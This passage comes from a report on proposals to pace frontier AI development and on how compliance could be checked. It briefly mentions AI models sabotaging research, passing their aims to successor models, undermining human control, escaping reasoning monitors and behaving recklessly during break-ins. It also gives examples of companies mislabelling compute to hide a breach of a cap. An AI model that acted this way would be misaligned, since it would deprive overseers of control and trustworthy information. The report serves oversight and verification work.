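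Companies can partly replace one input with another. If they have to delay using their newest agents, for example, they can run more experiments or hire more people. A rule therefore slows progress most when it limits the scarcest input, and researchers disagree about whether that is compute or labour.

### The takeoff model

Most of the published estimates come from the AI Futures Project's computer model of a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from helping researchers to far surpassing them. The model simulates a loop:

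1. People and AI agents design and run experiments, as far as the available compute allows.
2. The experiments lead to better algorithms, though each improvement is harder to find than the last.
3. Better algorithms and more training compute produce more capable models.
4. These models do more of the research, and the loop starts again.

The forecasters then simulate the same future with and without a restriction and compare when AI reaches milestones in each. At one milestone, AI matches the best human AI researchers and can fully automate AI research. At a later one, it outperforms top experts at nearly all white-collar work, and superintelligence comes after that.

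Lifland reports the results for waiting periods and a delayed pretraining run. Gould and Bostock used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project give a rough figure for a compute cap.

| Restriction | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
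| 14-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% compute cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

The figures for a 60-day wait differ mainly because they refer to different milestones. Slower research delays the next model, which must then wait too, so the delay grows with each model. Gould and Bostock's 126 days is just over four months, which fits well with Lifland's range for white-collar work.

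Both estimates come from one model, so their agreement does not confirm either. The model's results depend on how much AI already speeds up research, how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and how much a shortage of chips holds researchers back. Nobody has measured any of these well, so the forecasters choose plausible ranges. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and he notes "high uncertainty" in those for the 60- to 90-day wait. Members of the group also disagree about when AI will fully automate programming, and in August their median dates ranged from 2027 to 2030.

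Lifland's estimates for the 60- to 90-day wait also assume favourable conditions, namely that the rule takes effect in January 2027, a month away, and covers every small improvement to a model. A law that came a year later would miss the first year of any takeoff, and one that covered only major new models would not delay smaller improvements.

There are few independent estimates of these delays. One exists for perplexity limits, and simple arithmetic gives a rough check on the compute cap. Neither shows how soon AI will be able to do its own research, which matters most for the value of a waiting period.

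### Waiting periods

Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future models, though it could use the model for other work. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. Anthropic's own trial lasts 14 days per model.

A wait slows research without stopping it, because researchers continue with the best model that has already finished waiting. Suppose the help that AI gives to research doubles in strength every 120 days. A model that is 60 days old then gives

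2^(−60/120) ≈ 71%

as much help as the newest one. If all research depends on AI, it runs at 71% of full speed. If half does, the other half is unaffected and research as a whole runs at about 85%. The same calculation for other waits gives:

| Wait | Speed if all research depends on AI | Speed if half does |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 92% | 96% |
| 60 days | 71% | 85% |
| 90 days | 59% | 80% |
| 180 days | 35% | 68% |
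| 270 days | 21% | 61% |

These figures somewhat overstate the effect, because AI help would double more slowly once research slowed down, leaving older models less out of date. But if the doubling time fell to 30 days, a 60-day-old model would give only a quarter as much help as the newest one. A waiting period therefore has the largest effect when AI is improving fastest. Someone who doubts that AI will soon speed up its own development would give up little by supporting the rule, because they would expect it to cause little delay.

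The rule has other advantages. If companies may sell a model during the waiting period, the public can become familiar with the model before it helps design its successor. The wait also delays the point at which a misaligned model could sabotage research or pass its aims on to the next model.

The effect of a mandatory waiting period depends on which models have to wait. If the law covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, a company could introduce many small improvements and never trigger it. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small gains eventually add up to trigger a new one. The proposal also includes a minimum capability level, to keep the rule from covering large numbers of harmless models.

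Under annawang's proposal, a developer would send an auditor a hash (a short fingerprint of the exact version of the model) and could use that version only for safety testing until a waiting period ended. This is stricter than Amodei's rule, which restricts only capabilities research. The waiting period would initially last 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving many agents or long tasks, take longer to find. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

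The developer could keep training the model during the wait. annawang considered banning this but decided that a ban would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing and would let unused algorithms accumulate. The exception matters because training can make a model much more capable, and the wait restricts only what people do with the result.

Public release creates another loophole, because a rival or contractor might use a company's newest model for capabilities research that the company itself may not do with it. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) therefore distinguishes rules that cover only a company's internal use from uniform rules, which also cover outside use. Uniform rules are harder to enforce because millions of customers may have access to the model.

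Auditors would also have to decide when an agent is helping with capabilities research. The AI Futures Project would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade.

The group's August proposal suggested a much longer wait, perhaps nine months. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) suggests six months, or a freeze that bars companies from using any model made after January 2026 for AI research. Under the freeze, the permitted models would never improve, whereas after a year a company under a six-month wait could use models from the middle of that year.

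### Compute caps

Larsen and Dean want to limit the share of compute that goes into capabilities research. They define this as any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. It covers experimenting with algorithms, producing and filtering data, training better models, and running the agents that help with this work. Companies would publish how they divide their compute, and auditors would check the figures.

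In one example, a company that is not pacing uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 2% for customer work that it later trains on, which brings the capabilities share to 66%. It uses 19% to serve customers and 4% for other research. If it starts pacing, the capabilities share falls to 20%, while the share for serving customers rises to 51% and other research rises to 11%. The company gives up progress but can earn more from the models it already has.

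A cap needs no dangerous event to trigger it and starts to work at once. The estimated year of delay from a 15% cap looks plausible on a simple calculation. If the capabilities share fell from 66% to 15%, compute for that work would fall by a factor of 4.4. If a company's total compute then grew three- to fourfold a year, as spending at OpenAI and Anthropic has recently done, it would take

ln 4.4 / ln 4 ≈ 1.1 years, or ln 4.4 / ln 3 ≈ 1.3 years,

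to return to the old level. That puts compute for capabilities research about 13 to 16 months behind schedule. Progress might fall behind by less, since people would go on having ideas and would try to get more out of each chip.

A percentage cap allows more compute as companies buy more chips. Westover also suggests fixed limits, such as zero or 10% of what a company spent on compute at the end of 2026. If total compute spending tripled in 2027, the 10% limit would equal about 3% of spending by the end of that year.

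The AI Futures Project's August proposal set minimums for other uses instead. Companies would spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. They would publish the code and results of everything in the 25%, with limited exceptions, to avoid arguments about what counts as safety research. A company that used this share for capabilities research would then fund the work alone while its rivals shared the benefit. However, companies might keep their best code out of the safety work to protect their secrets, which would make the results less useful. The forecasters would therefore start the safety share at about 5% and raise it once the arrangement worked. They still assume that safety work at the full 25% would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on them directly, which would double the amount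 permitted for capabilities.

If the minimum for customers were 100%, the rule would amount to a pause. Companies could not train new frontier models, though they could still stockpile data or make existing models cheaper to run.

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes limits on inputs as easy to measure and agree on, but also fairly easy to game. For example, a company could sell a contractor access to its model and buy back the data the contractor produced with it, and this work would be recorded as serving a customer. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' conversations. A company could also move compute back to capabilities research as soon as the limit ended, so the delay might shrink afterwards.

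elifland and romeo judge caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap slows research immediately, while a wait has its greatest effect later, when AI does more of the work. Their combined effect would probably be smaller than the sum of the two estimates, because under a cap the newest models would be less far ahead of those that had finished waiting.

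An economic model casts some doubt on how much of the benefit of slowing AI development comes from the delay itself. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares two ways for a company to get more compute for safety research. It can take the compute from customers, which leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, or from capabilities research, which delays them. In the main example, moving compute from customers to safety research early on lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by at most one more percentage point.

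If that is right, the extra safety research reduces the risk far more than the delay does. Larsen and Dean would instead send most of the freed compute to customers. Gan's model limits how long any capability can be delayed, which rules out a slowdown of many years from the start. It also assumes that more compute advances safety research. If researchers mainly lack ideas or time to think, extra compute would help less and a delay would help more.

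### Delayed pretraining runs

A company can delay a pretraining run without anyone else's permission. The delay may last a fixed time (Anthropic's lasts at least six weeks) or until the company meets a safety condition.

The AI Futures Project estimates that a six-week delay would set AI development back by only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay, partly because of the algorithmic overhang. Researchers could also use the idle chips for experiments or continue to train existing models. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low, but he still expects the six-week delay to matter less than a 14-day wait that applied throughout a takeoff.

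The weeks of delay may be more useful than this comparison suggests if a company uses them to fix its security before a more capable model exists. To slow progress, however, delaying a run must be combined with limits on other research. A company could also easily evade the delay by calling its next large run additional training of an old model.

### Limits on perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes using perplexity to compare models from different developers and to set shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n tokens that actually came next, then

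log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n,

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as unsure as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens. Lower values mean better predictions. Pachocki argues that new and surprising abilities come mainly from such improvements, so a limit on perplexity would restrict general intelligence itself instead of the resources that go into it.

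OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on computer code they had not seen in training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This is stronger evidence of recent acceleration than Epoch AI's capability index, which has risen steadily since 2024, but the faster trend covers less than a year and all the models come from one company.

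Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. Successive models would move through that range in about seven weeks at the recent rate, compared with 11 months at the earlier rate.

He proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain perplexity level until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete goal, such as developing a replacement for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Those monitors tend to get weaker as perplexity falls, so a limit would stop developers from undermining one of their main safeguards before they had another.

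Developers would first have to agree on how to measure perplexity. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, each giving it a total log-probability of −1,050. If one splits the page into 1,500 tokens and the other into 2,100, their log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.50. Dividing by the number of characters instead would give both models the same result, so this problem looks solvable.

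Deliberate cheating is harder to rule out. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that assigns zero probability to every token containing the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick. Subtler ones might include unusual training data or a training task other than predicting the next token, and it may be unclear whether these count as cheating.

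A limit on pretraining also would not restrict the later stages of training, so models would continue to improve through those. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the rate of this improvement using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. It examines how their scores on Epoch AI's index depended on release date and on the perplexity of the underlying pretrained model. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models overall.

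If the same holds for closed frontier models, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress. A year-long limit would then delay progress by up to about six months, or three to eight months across the confidence interval. Ivanov is unsure that the result transfers, especially if a limit left companies able to improve their models only through later training and more computation per answer. Ivanov got similar results with code and with ordinary web text, which addresses critics' objection that OpenAI measured perplexity only on code.

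Larsen and colleagues think later training may be able to turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then make progress despite the limit. They also worry about an algorithmic overhang and about the unused methods leaking to other developers. They still support the proposal because even a flawed limit would give developers a common standard that they could tighten later, but they would prefer a compute cap or a waiting period.

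*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also calls perplexity a good candidate for one such measure. It quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A perplexity limit would cover those gains, which a limit on training compute would miss.

### Safety cases

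A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already write them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. If the pace of AI development depended on safety cases, a company would have to convince outside auditors, before deploying a model, that it will not cause serious harm or escape human control. If it failed to convince them, the company would stop development until it had dealt with their objections.

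Nobody can give a typical delay for this method. It is zero if every case succeeds and unlimited if none does.

The AI Futures Project described a related system in August, in which several independent groups would estimate the risk from a company's work in the period ahead. The company would have to keep the average estimate below a limit, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. That limit is extremely high by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules, for example, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. The AI Futures Project chose 1% because it thought the United States could not go much lower on its own without falling behind China.

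A monthly limit also allows risk to build up. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the combined risk would be about 42% after 18 months and 60% after 30. Regulators would therefore have to tighten the limit if the limit itself made the dangerous period longer.

### Compute caps or safety thresholds

Amodei prefers to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland and Westover prefer limits on compute or on the age of the models that companies use for research.

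The best argument for safety thresholds is that they slow development when slowing down reduces risk. A constant compute cap gains most of its extra time early, while models are still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project concedes that the time would be worth more later, when mistakes are more dangerous and better models can help with alignment. If a company discovers that a model is trying to pass its own aims on to its successor, the company should stop using that model, whatever share of its compute goes to research. Thresholds also reward companies for becoming safer, such as by paying for monitoring or keeping a model's reasoning readable, whereas a cap treats careful and careless companies alike.

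Westover answers that nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and could approve dangerous work. A regulator could also hide favouritism towards one company more easily in a complicated assessment than in a compute figure.

His other main objection is that deployment is only one source of danger. Thieves could steal an undeployed model or the method for making it. Waiting until a model is nearly too dangerous also leaves little room for error. Other companies and governments can see a company giving something up now, but they may not believe a promise to stop later. Finally, if a bad test result could halt development, companies would have a reason to run fewer tests that might reveal problems.

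Events in 2026 mostly support Westover's doubts about the evidence. Anthropic's tests gave no warning of how recklessly its models would behave in the summer's break-ins, so a safety case based on those tests could have been honest, convincing and wrong. However, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which a cap would not have singled out, after it did poorly on alignment tests. This shows that a safety judgement can stop a release even when it costs the company money.

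Westover also admits that safety cases could stop development for too long if auditors demanded proof that nobody can provide. This would delay benefits and might let an adversary get ahead.

Much of the disagreement is about what to do first. Westover would start with simple limits and use the time to develop a science of risk assessment. The AI Futures Project's August proposal follows a similar order and ideally ends with a risk limit. Leicht would also use several methods in sequence, including limits on inputs and safety standards. Any such plan needs a way to move from one stage to the next. Otherwise, a company with an excellent safety case would remain under the same cap as a company with none.

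## How compliance with a slowdown could be checked

Companies and governments are unlikely to slow down for long if they suspect their rivals are cheating. How easily they can check depends on what an agreement restricts, because some AI work needs only a good idea and a few computers, while other work needs a building full of chips.

### Which activities leave traces

A large training run is the easiest activity to notice because it keeps tens of thousands of chips busy for weeks in a data centre that draws as much electricity as a town. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), inspectors could verify, now or in the near future, the amount of compute and how its owners allocate it, partly because chips are countable and few companies own enough of them. But from the outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one serving customers with an old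 model.

| Activity | Physical trace | What a checker also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Large training run | Strong (chips, electricity, cooling) | Job records, to tell training from customer service |
| Experiments | Weak, inside a large data centre | Job records and code |
| AI agents doing research | Weak, since customers' agents use the same chips | The agents' instructions and output |
| Algorithmic work on a few chips | Almost none | Information from people |

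Work on algorithms is hard to detect because much of it uses little computing capacity. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. That corresponds to roughly 10^21 operations, or one hundred-thousandth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

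Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone who wants to advance frontier AI eventually has to test their ideas on many more chips. Large groups of chips are easier to detect than small ones, so large data centres are a sensible place to check compliance, even with rules about research.

### Verified compute disclosure

Larsen and Dean would have companies produce their audited compute figures in five steps:

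1. The company logs every job on its chips, including the user, the type and hours of chip time, the model, the data, and whether the results feed into training. One sample entry shows an employee's training script using 96,000 hours on GB200 chips.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents.
3. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities research (including work that also improves safety) and everything else.
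4. The company estimates how much compute is idle, including spare chips, chips under repair and new racks that nobody has started using.
5. It publishes the totals, and an independent auditor checks them.

How chips are converted into a common unit can determine whether a company appears to comply. Suppose a company serves customers with 80,000 H100s and does capabilities research on 7,000 newer chips. If each newer chip counts as 2.5 H100s, capabilities research takes 17.9% of the compute, which would break a 15% cap. If each counts as two, the share is 14.9%. Both ratios could be defensible, because a new chip may be much faster at one kind of calculation than at another. The parties would have to agree on the ratios in advance.

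Mislabelled jobs can hide a larger breach. In this made-up example, the cap is again 15%:

| Use of compute | Reported | Actual | What the company mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 54% | 49% | A contractor's agents, which produced training data for the company |
| Safety research | 20% | 16% | Tests of a new training method, filed as alignment work |
| Idle | 12% | 10% | Small experiments on chips listed as spares |
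| Capabilities research | 14% | 25% | |

The company seems to be just under the cap but is 10 percentage points over it. No single false label is large enough to look suspicious in the published totals, so the auditor has to examine individual jobs. Of all the compute, 11% has a false label. If the auditor picks 40 hours of compute at random, the chance of picking at least one mislabelled hour is

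1 − 0.89^40 ≈ 99%.

The auditor also has to recognise a false label. If the company's descriptions fool the auditor nine times out of ten, the chance of catching a false label falls to 36%, and the auditor would need about 200 samples to raise that chance to 89%. Sampling is therefore a strong check on crude cheating but a weaker one on jobs that are hard to classify.

Larsen and Dean consider their basic method too weak for an actual slowdown, when companies would have much more to gain from cheating. They argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6% even then. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%. Using 21% would be a serious violation, but it is still far below the 66% in their example of a company that is not pacing.

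The log is also useless if it leaves out some of the chips. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that this problem affects nearly every rule short of switching the chips off, including rules that never mention compute. For example, a company under a waiting period could run its newest model on unmonitored chips. Auditors would have to compare the log with chip purchases, electricity use and bills from cloud providers. They would also need a way to handle business customers who pay for a service that stores none of their conversations.

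An auditor can also check how quickly a company's models improve. If the company reports a large cut in capabilities research but its models keep improving as fast as before, the auditor has a reason to look more closely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, gives Anthropic's record of how well its pretrained models predict text. OpenAI had already released its own record, so outsiders can now compare the two companies' pretraining progress over time, though the measure does not capture reinforcement learning. A sudden improvement could also come from a lucky idea, so it would not prove that anyone had cheated.

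### Embedded evaluators

Job records show what a company's chips did, but not whether its staff ignored a warning. An evaluator working inside the company can ask the staff about this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models, for example on whether its monitors cover every deployment.

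Amodei wants the evaluators to examine training processes as well as finished models, and considers these evaluators the key to verifying any promise to pace development. Under Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the developer makes specific safety claims, and the evaluators try to confirm or refute them and publish the result. This makes it harder for a company to respond to unfavorable results by redefining what it promised.

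Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff had begun receiving employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six of them have workspace and company equipment. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

OpenAI started a more limited programme in November with four groups:

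| Evaluator at OpenAI | Task | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months studying whether models undermine human control and whether anyone would notice | Can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
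| Goodfire | Studies the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant its requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of compute. Transluce will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full, unredacted findings.

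Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that evaluators may ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. By December, the evaluator Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a conclusion (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the programme does not meet Altman's September promise of employee-like access (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

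Anthropic's arrangement goes further. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can redact the evidence for them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and share its main conclusions about risk, but readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

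There is some evidence that METR will contradict a company it reviews. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Working closely with companies also has drawbacks. METR admits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it was slow to contest redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solid nor particularly relevant.

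#### The banking precedent

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors inside large banks. Those supervisors can demand documents, order changes and impose penalties, but they have still missed serious problems. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades run from London, although dozens of government examiners worked at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left information about the trades out of its regular reports, and that its regulator had not followed up on warning signs.

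When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had not done enough to make the bank act quickly.

AI evaluators have less power than either group of supervisors. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges also doubts METR's independence because, as METR discloses, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Friendships are harder to regulate than financial ties, whereas Anthropic's criteria for independence can simply exclude evaluators who own its shares or depend on it financially.

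An auditor also has a reason not to upset a company that chooses and pays it. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the roughly $400,000 worth of AI tokens used in the METR inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. California's legislature has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028. Six leading companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). It would be safer for a shared fund or a government body to assign the auditors.

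Cotra (2026) objects on different grounds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that auditing is premature when there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI. Companies rarely make claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. This is a good reason to distrust a certificate that a model is "safe", but a much weaker objection to checking a slowdown, because an evaluator does not need a theory of alignment to find out whether a pretraining run has started or whether agents have used a new model before its waiting period ended.

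### Checks between rival states

The United States and China would each need evidence of compliance that is reliable even if the other government tries to falsify it. Neither would accept the other's word, or that of an evaluator who works for the other side's companies.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), proposes a "compute pause button" that would stop training runs above an agreed size. It combines three kinds of measures:

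- Hardware limits would make an oversized run difficult or impossible. With offline licensing, for example, a chip does only a certain amount of work before its owner needs a new licence, so an authority could impose a pause by issuing no more licences. Another design lets chips exchange data quickly only within a fixed group, which keeps owners from joining them into a larger cluster.
- Tracing would follow chips from the factory to their users through a worldwide registry, identity checks on buyers and later checks of the chips' location.
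- Legal controls would limit who may make, export or buy advanced chips, and how many.

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the system to taxation, where the law sets the rate, employers withhold the money and auditors look for fraud. They concede that some mechanisms are not ready, especially those that require changes to hardware. Chips already in use would lack the new limits unless someone retrofitted them, so a pause that began soon would have to rely on other checks.

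Inspectors could use a registry to find declared data centres, count the chips in each and compare the number with sales records. They would then have to find out what the chips were doing. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals, such as the division of compute between training and use, reveal too little to expose a secret project, and calls for tamper-resistant evidence about individual jobs. For instance, a device on the data centre's network could store a fingerprint of each job's data while the job runs. Inspectors would later choose some jobs at random and have the owner repeat them on computers that both sides trust. If the new fingerprint did not match, the owner would have to explain what the chips had really done.

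This kind of monitoring *around* the chips does not require either side to trust hardware that the other has made or modified. Monitoring *on* the chip would be more convenient, and might be based on confidential computing, which protects data during processing. Ruiloba Portilla (2025) examined existing standards for this technique as groundwork for minimum requirements, which experts still have to write.

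| Method | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Satellites, intelligence services and whistleblowers | In use for other purposes, including arms control |
| Embedded evaluators | Working at Anthropic, with limited pilots at OpenAI |
| Compute disclosure | Companies publish a few figures, while the audited version is a proposal |
| Confidential computing | Available, but without agreed requirements for verification |
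| Recording and repeating individual jobs | Research, early pilots and designs |
| Worldwide chip registry | Proposal |
| Chips with built-in limits on training | Proposal that needs further engineering |

Supporters of verification stress researchers' progress. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a field that already has pilot systems, which might eventually prove, for example, that certain chips run only existing models. But *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* calls for critics to look for flaws in its design on paper before anyone tests it in a laboratory.

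David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty signed today would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites, since it is much easier to see that a building has no power than to prove what its chips are computing. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work. Verification research could therefore make a treaty much cheaper, even if a treaty is possible without it.

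Some outside oversight of chips abroad already exists. *Verifying The Stack* (Alvarez & Marsal, 2026) refers to a compliance framework at G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and recommends a permanent role for outside overseers of American AI technology abroad. Alvarez & Marsal discloses that it helped build the system behind that framework. G42 has a strong reason to cooperate because it wants American chips, whereas a rival government might want inspectors to fail.

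### Restrictions on research

If an agreement limited only chips, companies could still make progress with better algorithms and data. Scher therefore asks how governments could verify a ban on certain AI research, without saying which research they should ban. He collects 28 mechanisms, a few of which prevent violations instead of detecting them:

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
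| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants |
| Known AI organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated code review, registered research plans |
| Known chips | 5 | Reviews of training code, monitoring of what AI agents work on |
| The spread of dangerous tools | 3 | Better protection of algorithms and of models that can do AI research |

Inspectors could check compliance partly by interviewing AI researchers. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers matter for frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview a good share of them. An official from the researcher's own country could attend each interview to prevent abuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. It also lets any member state demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another,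 although no country has ever used that right.

Interviews work best when inspectors already have leads, which whistleblowers could provide. Scher suggests rewarding them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An AI researcher in an authoritarian state would risk much more than a job, so Scher also proposes asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

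Full-time inspectors would watch the known organisations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Inspecting AI research would be harder, because a forbidden experiment can look like ordinary programming. Scher proposes that AI systems screen all code at the main developers and alert a human only when something looks wrong.

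Inspectors could also review the code for training runs on large, monitored clusters. If a secret team discovered a better algorithm on a few hidden chips and then used it in a large run, the inspectors might notice the unpublished method. Code review would make such discoveries less useful, though it would not prevent them.

Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, even if some violations went undetected, because most people and investors obey the law. He calls the figure speculative. The estimate is more plausible for companies and universities than for a government that secretly orders its scientists to continue.

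### Secrecy, cost and hidden data centres

Companies worry that inspectors will leak their methods, and governments worry about spies. Automated review can help, since it could report only that a piece of code breaks a rule, without showing anyone the code. But inspectors would then have to make sure that the software had examined all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Anthropic's redactions show that a company may insist on keeping information even from the public in its own country. Evaluators could still give a government the full evidence, much as Transluce will give its full findings to a board committee.

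Privacy is harder to protect when the rules cover research by AI agents. To find forbidden work, a classifier would have to scan people's requests to AI systems and the responses. AI companies already scan for some kinds of misuse, so scanning for AI research too would be technically easy. Scher warns that governments could use this scanning for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Limiting the scans to large corporate users would reduce that danger, but would also make it easier to hide a project by splitting it among many small accounts.

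Cost seems a weaker objection. The $400,000 in tokens for METR's inquiry is less than a thousandth of a percent of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Repeating 1% of all jobs would add about 1% to a company's compute use. Qualified evaluators are harder to find than funding, since they need many of the same skills as the companies' own researchers. Krywko also reports, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that AI is already changing faster than the methods for auditing it.

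Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem. If the world had chips equal to 20 million H100s and inspectors could account for 99% of them, the missing 200,000, running at 40% of their top speed, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about two weeks. A single facility of that size would need nearly 300 megawatts, so satellites or intelligence services would have a fair chance of finding it. Splitting the chips among many sites would make them harder to find but would also slow training. A few hundred hidden chips would be too few for a frontier training run but enough for many small experiments. The further a cheating state could get with these chips, the more its rivals would risk by signing an agreement.

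Algorithmic progress weakens any fixed compute limit over time. If better methods tripled what each operation could achieve every year, then after two years a run of 10^25 operations would achieve as much as a run of 9 × 10^25 did at the start. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given test score with less compute than before. This works for visible progress, but a secret project would not submit its models for testing, so the limit could stay too high for years.

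Compliance would be easier to check if a slowdown were agreed before AI systems can do AI research themselves. Until then, a secret project has to recruit experts, who can talk and might be missed at their old jobs. Afterward, it needs only chips and a copy of a capable model, and inspectors will have far fewer people to interview.

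## Antitrust law and politics in the United States

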